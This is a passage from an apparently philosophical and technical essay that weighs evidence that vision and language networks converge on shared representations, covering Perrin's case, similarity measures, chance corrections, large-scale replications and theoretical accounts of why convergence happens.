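| Heat radiation (Planck) | 6.1 |
| Heat radiation (Lorentz) | 7.7 |
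| Radioactivity (Rutherford) | 6.2 to 7.7 |
| Height distribution of grains (Perrin) | 7.05 |

The modern value is 6.02, so Perrin's figure was about 17% too high. But the agreement was remarkable because, as Perrin pointed out, his experiment could have given any value from zero to infinity. He eventually listed thirteen determinations, and within a few years they had ended almost a century of debate about whether atoms and molecules exist.

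Coko distinguishes two kinds of independence in Perrin's case. The methods were theoretically independent, because they concerned different phenomena and relied on different assumptions. An error in the theory of heat radiation would not have changed the number of grains under Perrin's microscope. The methods were also genetically independent, meaning that the researchers worked separately. Coko compares the researchers to witnesses who tell the same story without having had a chance to rehearse it. Perrin remarked that it was lucky most of them had made their measurements at the same time, without knowing one another's results, because nobody could then accuse them of adjusting their figures to match.

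Philosophers still disagree about how Perrin's argument worked. Robert Hudson thinks Perrin trusted one method, the height distribution, and used it to check the others. Van Fraassen thinks Perrin measured an important quantity in the theory of molecules without establishing that molecules exist. If Hudson is right, Perrin's case gives less support to arguments from agreement in general, which weakens one of the best precedents for realism about neural networks.

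Neural networks are much less independent in both senses. Two networks that differ only in their random starting values are like two thermometers from the same factory. Agreement between them suggests that neither is broken, but both could have the same design fault. Agreement between networks with different architectures and training data is stronger evidence, but their developers read one another's papers, copy successful designs and often use the same datasets. Perrin could also compare numbers for a single quantity, whereas Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between their top vision-language score of 0.16 and a perfect 1 is noise or a major difference.

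### Rival explanations

The most serious rival to Recovery is that models converge because people tend to photograph and write about the same things. Brides appear with wedding cakes far more often than with toothbrushes in both albums and stories, though most brides presumably use a toothbrush on their wedding day. A vision model and a language model could therefore both place brides near cakes because of what people choose to record.

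Recording devices also have a human bias. Ordinary cameras register the wavelengths we can see, and microphones cover roughly the range we can hear. Most of what they record is about our own size, so a typical collection of photographs shows objects such as chairs but not quarks. On this view, networks are converging on the statistics of the human-scale world. A network trained only on simulations of quantum systems, or on the distribution of matter between galaxies, might settle on something quite different. A realist can reply that a network trained on all these data together would find their underlying structure. But people would still have designed the instruments and decided what to measure. Physicists also use different theories at different scales, and these theories do not always fit together, so even a network trained on everything might end up with a patchwork of models.

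This objection is stronger against the claim that all of reality has a single structure than against realism in general. People's choices affect which dogs are photographed but not how many legs dogs have. Networks that share the statistics of the human-scale world may therefore have recovered real structure in that part of the world. However, a similarity score does not distinguish agreement about dogs' legs from agreement about photographers' habits.

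Similar architectures are another possible cause of convergence. Huh and colleagues describe AI systems as increasingly homogeneous, and note that developers build more and more of them on a few pretrained models. They also mention the "hardware lottery", Sara Hooker's term for the advantage of designs that happen to suit the available chips. If the successful designs all favour certain kinds of solution, networks could converge because of how they are built.

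Training objectives overlap too, even when they look different. Many language models learn to predict the next word in a text. Some vision models learn to fill in hidden parts of a picture, and others learn to tell whether two views come from the same picture. All these tasks reward a network for learning which things tend to occur together. Similar objectives could therefore produce similar representations, although a realist will reply that which things occur together is partly a fact about the world.

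Huh and colleagues concede that researchers' preference for human-like systems may also contribute to convergence. Developers keep the designs that do well on tests people care about and abandon the rest, so the networks available for comparison are a selected sample. The abandoned designs might have been less alike.

Gyges considers several of these rival explanations, describing today's networks as "fruit of the same tree planted in the same soil", but finds them unlikely, partly because vision models resemble language models even when trained without captions or labels, and because models trained only on text can compress images and sound. The first result is good evidence that labels don't cause the similarity, but people still took the pictures, and their choice of subjects could explain it. Shared subject matter is a weaker explanation for the compression result. However, that result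 may show that language models can detect repetition and other patterns in many kinds of data, which would not require them to share a model of reality with anything else.

Gyges also argues that we can safely reject the hypothesis of no correlation between different models' representations. This is justified if the scores are clearly above chance, but rejecting that hypothesis does not favour realism, since all of realism's rivals predict a correlation too. Landau and Keren similarly write that the evidence remains compatible with the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

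### How far should convergence change our minds?

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the rivals matter so much. Let *R* be the hypothesis that networks are recovering a structure independent of observers, and *H* the hypothesis that their similarity comes only from shared human data. Let *C* be the observation that they converge. Bayes's rule gives the odds after the observation:

$$\frac{P(R\mid C)}{P(H\mid C)}=\frac{P(R)}{P(H)}\times\frac{P(C\mid R)}{P(C\mid H)}$$

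Suppose the two hypotheses start at even odds, and convergence has a probability of 0.9 under *R* and 0.8 under *H*. The last fraction is then 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and the probability of *R* rises only from 50% to 53%. Convergence is likely under both hypotheses, so observing it gives us little reason to choose between them.

Now suppose that researchers train networks on data that people did not make or select. The probability of convergence is still 0.9 under *R*, but it falls to 0.2 under *H* because the supposed cause of the similarity is gone. Starting again from even odds, convergence would raise the probability of *R* to 82%.

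| Illustrative test | Probability of convergence under *R* | Probability of convergence under *H* | Probability of *R* if networks converge | Probability of *R* if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human data | 0.9 | 0.8 | 53% | 33% |
| Non-human data | 0.9 | 0.2 | 82% | 11% |

The test on non-human data is also riskier for the realist, since a failure would reduce the probability of *R* to 11%. The test's value depends on how thoroughly the researchers remove human influence. If they used telescope images that astronomers had selected as interesting, the probability of convergence under *H* might be 0.5 instead of 0.2, and convergence would raise the probability of *R* only to 64%.

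Repeating the test on human data would add little support for *R*, because under *H* the same data cause every result. Once we have seen the first result, the others are close to what *H* predicts. Ten results would raise the probability of *R* to 76% only if they were independent, with each multiplying the odds by 1.125. By contrast, Perrin's additional measurements added substantial evidence for molecules. If there were no molecules, and each of four further methods had an independent one-in-ten chance of landing near the first value, all four would do so about once in 10,000 attempts.

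The result also depends on the starting odds. If someone initially gives *R* a probability of 10%, convergence on human data raises it to 11%, and convergence on non-human data raises it to 33%. Some philosophers object that the no-miracles argument leaves out the starting odds, a mistake they call the base-rate fallacy. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*, every true theory succeeds and 5% of false ones do. If one theory in fifty is true, a successful theory has only about a 30% chance of being true. Nobody knows the corresponding base rate for theories, or for networks. But experiments can change how strongly the evidence favours one explanation over another, whatever odds people start from.

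The calculation treats *R* and *H* as the only possibilities, but both could be partly true. Similar architectures might also cause convergence even on non-human data, so a good test would have to vary the architectures and objectives too.

### Laudan's objection

Laudan challenged the link between success and truth by listing successful theories that were later judged false. His examples include the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the four humours in medicine, phlogiston (a substance supposedly released by burning), caloric (a fluid thought to be heat) and the ether thought to carry light. He reckoned that for every highly successful past theory whose terms we still think refer to real things, one could find half a dozen whose terms do not.

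The list has serious weaknesses as an inductive argument that today's theories are probably false. Laudan did not choose his examples at random, and it is unclear how he arrived at the ratio of six to one. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi drew a random sample of 40 theories and found that scientists still accepted 72% of them, had abandoned 15% and were debating 12%. This doesn't settle the matter either, because a currently accepted theory may not have been around long enough to fail. But Laudan's objection doesn't have to rely on induction, since a few clear cases are enough to challenge the claim that only truth can explain success.

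The cases also give us reason to be cautious about inferring truth from agreement. Suppose we trained several large language models only on chemistry written before 1770. They would probably agree that burning releases phlogiston, and the bigger models might agree more closely because they had learned the texts better. We could not conclude from their agreement that phlogiston exists.

Realists usually reply that the successful parts of the old theories survived. Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos separate the assumptions that produced a theory's successful predictions from those the predictions did not need. The caloric theory's successes, for example, did not depend on the assumption that heat is a material substance. Henri Poincaré, and later John Worrall, identified the surviving part as structure. Augustin Fresnel worked out equations for how much light is reflected where two materials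 meet, and explained them by vibrations in an ether. James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism kept the equations but replaced the explanation. Poincaré held that such equations describe real relations between things whose nature we cannot know.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford suspects that hindsight makes these replies look better than they are. Realists use present theories to decide both which parts of an old theory were true and which parts made it successful, so it is unsurprising that the two match. Psillos answers that one can often identify the successful parts without the later theory. Before Einstein's theory of gravity replaced Newton's, astronomers knew that Newton's accounted for 531 arcseconds per century of the slow shift in Mercury's orbit and left a small remainder unexplained. Even if Psillos is right, the survival of Newton's law shows only continuity. The realist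 must also infer that the law survived because it was roughly true, and this inference has the same form as the step from Convergence to Recovery.

Laudan's induction applies poorly to neural networks. Modern networks are too recent to have a comparable list of abandoned representations. His examples also mostly concern things nobody could observe, such as caloric and the ether, whereas much of what networks learn from photographs concerns dogs, chairs and other things we can check. The induction has more force against networks that model proteins or particles.

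The reply from structure carries over more naturally, because a kernel also describes how items are related but not what the items are. But Fresnel's equations survived intact, while the similarity between vision and language models is slight. To make the comparison convincing, researchers would have to identify a particular part of the shared structure and show that it persists from one generation of networks to the next.

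The reply from working parts may be easier to test in networks than in the history of science. Researchers can remove part of a representation and see whether the network's predictions get worse. They can do this before anyone has built the network's successor, which avoids Stanford's problem of hindsight. If the parts that mattered for prediction were also the ones later networks kept, realists would have better evidence than a similarity score. They would still have to rule out that both generations of networks depended on the same human habits in their data.

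## How much do networks converge?

The convergence argument depends on its first premise, Convergence, which measurements from 2024 seemed to support. Researchers have since corrected those measurements for chance, repeated them on millions of pictures and added newer models, and their results support a narrower premise.

### The measurements of 2024

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models. They tested each model on 19 image classification tasks and counted a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best result among the 78. They grouped the models by the number of tasks solved and calculated the average mutual nearest-neighbour score within each group, using 1,000 photographs of places and ten neighbours per photograph. The models that solved the most tasks resembled one another closely, while the weaker ones varied much more.

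The sample is less diverse than it sounds. Forty-nine of the models have the same small architecture and training objective, and differ only in their training images, some realistic and others synthetic. A model trained only on synthetic images will probably do badly on photographs and also represent them oddly. The trend may therefore partly reflect which models were trained on realistic images, rather than competence itself.

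The comparison between vision models and language models, on the 1,024 captioned Wikipedia pictures, is more informative. Huh and colleagues used several kinds of vision model and three families of language model. They measured a language model's ability by how well it predicted 4 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. Language models that predicted better resembled the vision models more closely, and the relation was roughly linear. Better vision models also resembled language models more closely.

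The top score of 0.16 means that a picture and its caption shared, on average, 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours. This is about sixteen times the overlap expected by chance, but more than eight of the ten neighbours did not match.

Short captions account for some of the gap. Huh and colleagues had a language model summarise long descriptions of pictures at several lengths. The longer the description, the more closely the language models resembled the vision models.

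They also tried a version of CKA that counts only an input's nearest neighbours, and varied the number of neighbours. With few neighbours, similarity rose clearly with model ability, but the trend became less consistent as the number grew towards the whole collection. So even in 2024 there were signs that the degree of convergence depended on which part of the structure one measured.

### Why bigger networks look more alike

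Some of the growth in similarity comes from the size of the networks. Gröger and colleagues prove that the CKA expected by chance rises with the width of the networks, meaning the number of entries in their vectors. In the simplest case, two networks assign random vectors with *d* entries to the same *n* inputs, and the expected score is roughly

$$\text{CKA by chance}\approx\frac{d}{n+d}$$

With 1,024 inputs, this gives 0.2 for vectors with 256 entries, 0.5 for 1,024 entries and 0.8 for 4,096. The value rises because a kernel includes each input's similarity to itself. As random vectors get longer, the similarity between different inputs becomes tiny by comparison. Both kernels then have large numbers on the diagonal and almost nothing elsewhere, so they match even though the networks have nothing in common.

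Vectors in real networks are far from random, so their chance scores should be lower than these. But when Gröger and colleagues used the same 1,024 pictures to compare vision models that differed only in width, the chance level still rose with width (correlation 0.88). The mutual nearest-neighbour score largely avoids this problem because its chance level depends only on the number of neighbours and the number of inputs.

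Depth inflates both kinds of score because researchers keep only the best match among all pairs of layers. Comparing a 12-layer network with a 24-layer one gives 288 pairs, while comparing a 24-layer network with an 80-layer one gives 1,920. The highest of 1,920 chance scores will usually exceed the highest of 288. Since more capable networks tend to be wider and deeper, chance alone can make scores rise with capability.

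To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions, so that a picture of an apple may end up with the caption of a bridge. They then repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers, and do this hundreds of times. Shuffling destroys the connection between pictures and captions but leaves the networks as wide and deep as before. If *s* is the original score and *c* is a threshold that about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, the corrected score is

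$$s_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{s-c}{1-c}$$

and anything below the threshold counts as zero. For example, if two networks have a CKA of 0.60 and the threshold is 0.50, their corrected score is 0.20.

They applied this to all 204 pairings of 12 language models with 17 vision models, and calculated how strongly each measure rose with the language model's ability.

| Measure | Correlation with ability before correction | After correction |
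|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA without each input's similarity to itself | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Nearest-neighbour score, 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Nearest-neighbour score, 100 neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The correction removes most of the trend in CKA, though a positive correlation of 0.45 remains. All 204 pairs were still more similar than chance on both kinds of measure, but only the nearest-neighbour score clearly shows vision and language models becoming more alike as they improve.

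Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on shared neighbourhoods rather than a shared overall geometry. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student Aristotle, who discussed relations between things in his *Categories*. The models agreed on which items were near each other, but not on how near they were. On a form of CKA that responds only to the exact distances between very close items, most pairs of models agreed no better than chance after correction.

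Shuffling breaks every link between a picture and its caption, whether the link comes from the world or from people's habits. The corrected trend is therefore good evidence for Convergence, but it adds nothing to the case for Recovery.

### Which items are related, and how far apart they are

Unlike CKA, the nearest-neighbour score considers only nearby items and ignores their distances. You et al. point out that either difference could explain why one trend survived and the other did not. To separate the effects of these differences, they needed a measure that covers the whole collection but ignores distances.

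They compared networks using the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs in a network's representation. An engineer connecting towns with as little cable as possible would use the same kind of layout. It has no loops, so *n* inputs need *n* − 1 links. They then counted how many links two networks had in common.

In the earlier example of five animals, network A has the links dog–wolf, wolf–cat, cat–jellyfish and jellyfish–octopus. Network B has cat–dog, dog–wolf, wolf–jellyfish and jellyfish–octopus. Two of the four links match, so the score is 0.5. With 1,024 inputs, unrelated networks would score only about 0.002.

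On the same 204 pairs of models, with the same correction for chance, the overlap between trees was above chance for every pair and generally rose with model size. Its rank correlation with the nearest-neighbour score was 0.97. You and colleagues conclude that convergence is not confined to local neighbourhoods.

However, a minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, because that is the shortest way to connect the item to the rest. Much of the tree is therefore local, so a high correlation with the nearest-neighbour score is to be expected. You and colleagues note that individual links need not be long and that the tree does not capture the full global geometry. Their result shows that the agreement is not limited to isolated clusters, but it provides little evidence about whether two networks place dogs and bridges a similar distance apart.

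To bring distances back in, they kept the same neighbours and the same tree links but reduced the credit for each match if the two networks disagreed about its length. After rescaling the distances in each network, the credit for a pair with distances $D_A$ and $D_B$ is

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\ln D_A-\ln D_B|}{t}\right)$$

where *t* is the tolerance. Identical distances get full credit, and a smaller *t* punishes any difference more severely.

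| Tolerance *t* | Credit if the distances differ by 10% | Share of the nearest-neighbour score that remains | Share of the tree score that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 86% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39% | 35% |
| 0.01 | less than 0.0001 | 6% | 5% |

The scores have to fall as the tolerance shrinks, so the fall alone is weak evidence of disagreement. The figures in the upper rows are roughly what one would expect if distances between matched items typically differed by 10 or 20%. Differences of that size may not mean close agreement, because distances in spaces with so many dimensions often vary little.

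The effect on the trend is more telling, because if a stricter tolerance shrank every score by the same factor, larger models would still score higher than smaller ones. Within families of language models, the rank correlation between size and the nearest-neighbour score was 0.91 when distances didn't count, but 0.38 with a tolerance of 0.1. For vision models, the same change lowered it only from 0.76 to 0.71. It fell sharply, to 0.36, only at a tolerance of 0.0001, where less than a thousandth of the original score remained and a few coincidences could affect the ranking. The evidence that distances converge less than relations as models grow is therefore stronger for language models than for vision models.

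You et al. found the same general pattern when they replaced distance with cosine similarity, and again with videos and text. But for pictures they used the same 1,024 Wikipedia items as before, with ten neighbours. If that collection is too small to reveal fine distinctions, their method has the same limitation.

### From a thousand pictures to fifteen million

A collection of 1,024 pictures may contain only a handful of cars, so two networks can agree on a particular car's neighbours because there are no better candidates. In a much larger collection, the neighbours might reasonably differ, with a vision model placing the car near others photographed from the same angle and a language model placing its caption near others that mention the same make.

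For example, suppose two networks sort items into the same 100 categories but arrange the items within each category in unrelated ways. If each category has 11 members, an item's ten nearest neighbours are the other ten members of its category in both networks, so the score is 1. If the collection becomes 100 times larger, each item shares its category with 1,099 others. The expected score with ten neighbours then falls to 10/1,099, or about 0.009, although neither network has changed. If the number of neighbours also rose to 1,099, the score would still be 1.

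Comparing a fixed number of nearest neighbours becomes a stricter test as the collection grows. Ten neighbours make up the nearest 1% of 1,024 items but less than a millionth of 15 million. When the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the collection, the test stays equally strict and the score stays about the same.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues ran this test on real networks in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026). Efros, who had objected to the Wikipedia captions, is a co-author. The team compared DINOv2, a vision model trained without captions, with the language model OpenLLaMA. They kept the original 1,024 items but looked for their neighbours in larger collections, first a million items from Wikipedia and then 15 million captioned pictures from the wider web.

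| Neighbours | Score with 1,024 items | Score with 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |

When they set the number of neighbours to 1% of the collection, the score remained stable.

Pairs of networks that worked with the same kind of input scored much higher. With one neighbour, two sizes of OpenLLaMA scored between 0.59 and 0.62 as the collection grew, and two sizes of DINOv2 between 0.35 and 0.45. Their scores fell by half at most, compared with a roughly fifty-fold fall for pictures and text, so a larger collection does not always eliminate agreement between networks. These pairs are close relatives, however, and one would expect them to agree on details. DINOv2 and CLIP, two vision models with different training, are a fairer comparison. They agreed less than the close relatives, but their score fell far less than the score between pictures and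 text.

The low scores are still far above chance. With 15 million items and ten neighbours, unrelated networks would score less than one in a million, so 0.008 is about 12,000 times chance. At 1,024 items, the score was only about 14 times chance. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so beating chance is not the issue.

If the networks agreed on broad categories and nothing finer, a collection 15,000 times larger should have cut the score by a similar factor. With ten neighbours, the score fell by a factor of only 17. This could mean that agreement fades gradually as the distinctions become finer, but most of the surviving matches that Koepke and colleagues examined were near-duplicates that their filters had missed, such as the same picture with a slightly different crop, so little of the remaining agreement may concern what the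 pictures show.

Several other explanations for the fall were ruled out. Longer captions raised the scores but did not prevent the fall. Larger models and a new search for the best layers at each size did not prevent it either. The move from Wikipedia to the wider web changed the type of material as well as the amount, but the scores were already falling within Wikipedia.

The nearest-neighbour score can fall even when two networks don't disagree. In another experiment, Koepke and colleagues gave each caption up to 12 pictures instead of one. The vision model's nearest neighbours then tended to be other pictures with the same caption, while the language model's had to be different captions. The ten-neighbour score dropped from 0.119 to 0.012, but CKA and RSA barely changed. The researchers treat this drop as a flaw in the measure.

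### Newer models and finer distinctions

Huh and colleagues expected similarity to keep rising as language models improved. Koepke and colleagues tested this with 19 language models from the original study and 36 newer ones. They fitted a straight line to the original models' results and checked how well it predicted the newer models' similarity to DINOv2.

How well the old line predicts the newer models' similarity to DINOv2 depends on how one measures ability. It predicted somewhat when ability was measured by predicting text (R² = 0.49) or by a test of common-sense inference (R² = 0.30). (An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and zero means the line does no better than predicting the newer models' average every time.) For tests of science, mathematics, general knowledge and logic, R² ranged from −0.58 to −1.75, so the line did worse than the average. Newer models that beat the best of the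 original ones on these tests did not resemble DINOv2 more closely. When similarity was measured with CKA and RSA, corrected for chance, the old line failed on all six tests.

A realist could object that arithmetic scores may be the wrong measure, because a model can get better at arithmetic without learning more about what pictures show. This is plausible, but Huh and colleagues had themselves reported that language models closer to DINOv2 in their representations did better at mathematics. A stronger objection is that Koepke and colleagues kept the vision models fixed, so they did not test what happens when vision and language models improve together. They did use four sizes of DINOv2, and the largest showed the same levelling off. The comparison also requires access to a model's activations, which leaves out the most capable closed models.

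To find out what vision and language models do share, the researchers used an AI model to write captions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes. The similarity between vision and language models was 83 to 92% of the similarity between two vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51 to 58% when measured by RSA, which gives weight to the full ranking of distances.

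Comparing only the three directions along which the items vary most gave an RSA of 0.75 between a vision model and a language model. Including all the other directions lowered it to 0.55. For two vision models or two language models, including them made almost no difference. These other directions therefore contain real structure, which is similar among models of the same kind but differs between vision and language models.

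Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share a coarse layout of categories but organise the details differently. When they compared only photographs within the same class, however, the agreement between vision and language models was 77 to 85% of the agreement between vision models, a higher percentage than for the overall ranking. This may be partly because vision models also agree less with one another on such fine distinctions. Even so, the two kinds of model have more in common within classes than the conclusion suggests.

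Longer captions increased the alignment between vision and language models, as Huh and colleagues had found, but the gains stopped somewhere between 100 and 250 words. Language models given the same captions aligned closely with one another at every length, so noise in the language models did not cause the plateau.

### How the results fit together

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer a statistical model that makes sense of most of these findings. Each object has a small number of attributes out of a very large set, and a network represents the object by adding up one direction for each attribute:

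$$f(X)=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{attributes of }X} m_i\,a_i+\text{noise}$$

Here $a_i$ is the network's direction for attribute *i*, and $m_i$ is that attribute's weight in the network. Each object has the same attributes in every network, but the directions, weights and noise differ between networks.

If the directions are nearly perpendicular, the similarity between two objects is roughly the sum of the contributions from the attributes they share. Suppose a dog and a cat share the attributes "animal", "furry" and "pet", while a dog and an octopus share only "animal". In one network, every shared attribute might contribute 0.2, so the dog's similarity is 0.6 to the cat and 0.2 to the octopus. In another, "animal" might contribute 0.3 and the others 0.1 each, so the similarities are 0.5 and 0.3. Both networks place the dog closer to the cat, but the gap is 0.4 in the first and 0.2 in the second.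 Gröger et al. and You et al. found this pattern.

The same model can explain what happens in large collections, although Bangachev and colleagues do not apply it to them. In a small collection, few items share many attributes with a given dog, and every network will place them nearest to it. Among 15 million pictures, thousands of dogs might share all the main attributes. Which ten come out nearest then depends only on the weights and the noise, which differ between networks.

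Bangachev and colleagues also predicted that networks should agree more about common words than about rare ones, because noise should be lower where a network has had more training data. They found this in comparisons between language models and text-embedding models, which are designed to turn text into vectors. Their model assumes that there is one correct list of attributes, so it can show how a shared list would produce the observed scores, but it cannot be evidence that the world supplies such a list.

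Realists can point out that networks trained on pictures and networks trained on text agree far more than chance would predict on which things are broadly alike. In the original study, this agreement was higher among more capable models, and differences in width or depth did not explain the increase. Imperfect agreement does not refute the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, because Huh and colleagues expected a limit on similarity when two kinds of data carry different information. A 500-word caption leaves out much of what a photograph contains, including details that a vision model may use to rank one dog above another.

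Pragmatists can point out that the pattern of agreement looks much like what the Umwelt Representation Hypothesis predicts. Vision models share fine structure with each other, as do language models, but the overlap between the two groups is mostly coarse. That overlap may also reflect the categories that matter to the people who took the photographs and wrote the captions. But vision and language models differ in both their inputs and their training tasks, so the experiments cannot show whether the separate clusters come from different purposes, as a pragmatist would say, or just from missing information, which a realist can accept.

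The convergence argument can then claim only that networks, as they improve, agree more on which things are broadly alike, at least up to a point. Two maps could match to that extent if they placed the same towns in the same regions but differed on most of the streets. A defender of a single correct world model must then either show that the finer differences would vanish if both networks had the same information, or explain why they don't matter. Koepke and colleagues suggest an experiment that bears on the first option, in which one system describes a picture in words and another rebuilds it from the description, to see what gets lost.

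## Why networks might converge, and on what

The cause of convergence determines whether we should expect networks to keep becoming more alike, and whether we can learn anything about the world from the structure they share. Huh and colleagues propose three pressures that could push networks towards the same representation, and work out what that representation would be in an idealised world.

### Three pressures

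The pressure called multitask scaling comes from the number of tasks a network has to perform. Each training example and task rules out some representations, so fewer are good enough for a hundred tasks than for ten. This leaves fewer options for general-purpose networks. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, called this the contravariance principle, because the number of solutions falls as the difficulty of the task rises. A single training objective can also contain many tasks. Predicting the next word of web pages, for example, requires geography on one page and arithmetic on another.

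A small set of solutions can still contain very different ones. The equation *x*² = 10,000 has only two solutions, but they are 200 apart. A hard set of tasks might likewise leave only a few workable representations that have little in common. The argument also assumes that the networks face the same tasks, or at least tasks with the same demands. If two groups of networks had different tasks, each group might converge on its own small set of solutions, which researchers can test.

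In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove a version of the principle for networks that solve the same task with few neurons to spare. Suppose that in each of two adjacent layers, a linear map plus a shift turns one network's vectors into the other's. Then many neurons in the earlier layer must also match one for one, apart from their order and scale. If the layer has *d* neurons, and the task cannot be done with fewer than *m* neurons whose nonlinear behaviour affects the result, the matching share is at least *m*/*d*. In a layer of 100 neurons, at least 80 must match if the task needs 80, but an easy task that needs 10 guarantees only 10 matches. They also prove that linear agreement in the last layer implies linear agreement in the earlier ones. They conclude that convergence between brains and networks is "probably inevitable" when tasks are hard enough. But their theorems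 assume that the networks share a task and already agree in part, and most trained networks have many more neurons than they need.

The capacity hypothesis holds that larger networks are more likely to converge. If there is one best representation for a given objective, a small network may be unable to express it and will learn its own approximation, whereas two large networks are more likely to reach it, even if their architectures differ. This assumes that a single optimum exists, that different objectives share it, and that training can find it with the data available. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) gives a more cautious version, in which networks with more parameters have a wider range of possible behaviours, so the ranges of two architectures are more likely to overlap. Overlap makes agreement possible, but the two networks may still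 learn different behaviours.

Greater capacity could even make networks diverge, since a larger network can fit the same data in more ways. Huh and colleagues therefore add a simplicity bias, arguing that deep networks favour simple fits to the data and that larger networks do so more strongly. This bias produces convergence only if the same functions are simple for different architectures. The unit circle has the equation *r* = 1 in polar coordinates and *x*² + *y*² = 1 in Cartesian coordinates, and which functions are simple may similarly depend on the architecture. For convergence to support realism, the simplest fit must also be accurate. Huh and colleagues mention that some scientists think the fundamental laws of nature are simple, but simple laws would be little evidence that the simplest summary of a billion web photographs is accurate.

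### Convergence without the three pressures

Networks can also converge for a different reason. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, study deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. The whole network is equivalent to a single matrix, but infinitely many combinations of layers produce that same matrix. For example, doubling the weights into a neuron and halving the weights out of it leaves the output unchanged, but it stretches the vectors between the layers in one direction, which changes the kernel. Almost all of the best solutions therefore have kernels that differ from one another.

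The training method determines which of them a network learns. Most networks learn by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, each based on a few examples. The randomness of these steps acts like a penalty on solutions where single examples would still change the weights a lot. In this model, the penalty leaves only one representation, apart from rotation and overall scale. Two networks of different width and depth, trained on differently transformed versions of the same inputs, therefore have a CKA of exactly 1 between any layer of one and any layer of the other.

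Ziyin and Chuang stress that none of the three pressures is responsible. There is only one task, and all the competing solutions compute the same function, so none computes a simpler function than another. A defender of the simplicity hypothesis could reply that the hidden penalty is closely related to a simplicity bias, because both are side effects of training. But according to the proof, weight decay, a common technique that keeps weights small, is one of six ways to break the convergence, whereas Huh and colleagues list it as a possible source of the simplicity bias that is supposed to bring networks together.

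Another of the six is more relevant to the dispute between realists and pragmatists. In this model, the final representation stays the same under a reversible transformation of the inputs but changes under a reversible transformation of the target outputs. So a new sensor that preserves all the information makes no difference, as realists predict, while a new task does, as pragmatists predict. This result may not carry over to real networks, because the model's middle layers all hold the same representation and do little useful work, unlike those of real networks.

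### From events to a kernel

Huh and colleagues derive their proposed endpoint for a world made up of a sequence of separate events. In that world, each observation function, whether it yields pixels or words, is deterministic and one-to-one, so the same event always gives the same observation and different events always give different ones.

The next step is to choose a time window and count how often each pair of observations occurs within it. This gives a joint probability $P(a,b)$ for every pair and a marginal probability $P(a)$ for each observation.

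A contrastive learner is a network that receives pairs of observations and has to tell which pairs occurred close together. It sees positive pairs, which come from the same window, and negative pairs, whose members come from independent random moments. A pair $(a,b)$ turns up among the positives with probability $P(a,b)$ and among the negatives with probability $P(a)P(b)$. If the learner sees equally many of both, the odds that a given pair is positive are the ratio of these two numbers. The logarithm of the ratio is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

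$$\text{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Pointwise mutual information is positive for things that occur together more often than chance would predict, zero for things that are independent, and negative for things that occur together less often than chance would predict. If positive and negative pairs are not equally common in contrastive training, the log odds of every pair shift by the same constant.

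The learner has to express its log odds as the inner product of the two observations' vectors. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the best it can do is

$$\langle f(a),f(b)\rangle=\text{PMI}(a,b)+c$$

The left-hand side is an entry in the network's kernel, so the equation fixes the whole kernel up to the constant $c$. Because observation is one-to-one, two pixels or two words co-occur exactly as often as the events behind them. A network trained only on pictures and a network trained only on text should therefore reach the same kernel.

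### A world of three colours

If red, orange and blue are the only events and each makes up a third of the total, two independent draws would give any particular ordered pair with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. The table uses natural logarithms. For mixed pairs, it gives the probability of one order only, such as red and then orange.

| Pair | Joint probability | Ratio to chance | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
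| red–red | 1/6 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| orange–orange | 1/6 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| blue–blue | 2/9 | 2 | 0.69 |
| red–orange | 1/9 | 1 | 0 |
| red–blue | 1/18 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| orange–blue | 1/18 | 0.5 | −0.69 |

Red and orange occur together as often as chance predicts, and both tend to occur with blue less often than that. A network that learned this kernel would place red closer to orange than to blue.

The constant is needed here because no set of vectors has exactly the inner products in the table. A vector's inner product with itself is its squared length, so red would have length 0.64 and blue 0.83. Two vectors of these lengths cannot have an inner product below −0.53, but the table gives −0.69. Adding about 0.15 to every entry solves the problem. Huh and colleagues prove that a suitable constant exists whenever the co-occurrence statistics are smooth enough.

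Now suppose this world's language has one word, "warm", for both red and orange. The word makes up 2/3 of the text. Two uses of "warm" occur together with probability 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/9 + 1/9 = 5/9, against 4/9 by chance, so the ratio is 1.25. "Warm" and "blue" occur together with probability 1/9, against 2/9 by chance.

| Pair of events | PMI from pictures | PMI from text |
|---|---|---|
| red–red | 0.41 | 0.22 |
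| orange–orange | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| red–orange | 0 | 0.22 |
| blue–blue | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| red–blue | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| orange–blue | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The two models no longer converge to the same endpoint. In the pictures, red's entry with itself is 0.41 higher than its entry with orange, but in the text the two entries are equal, so adding a constant cannot make the pictures and text match. A larger network or more text would not help either, because the language model has already reached the best solution for its data.

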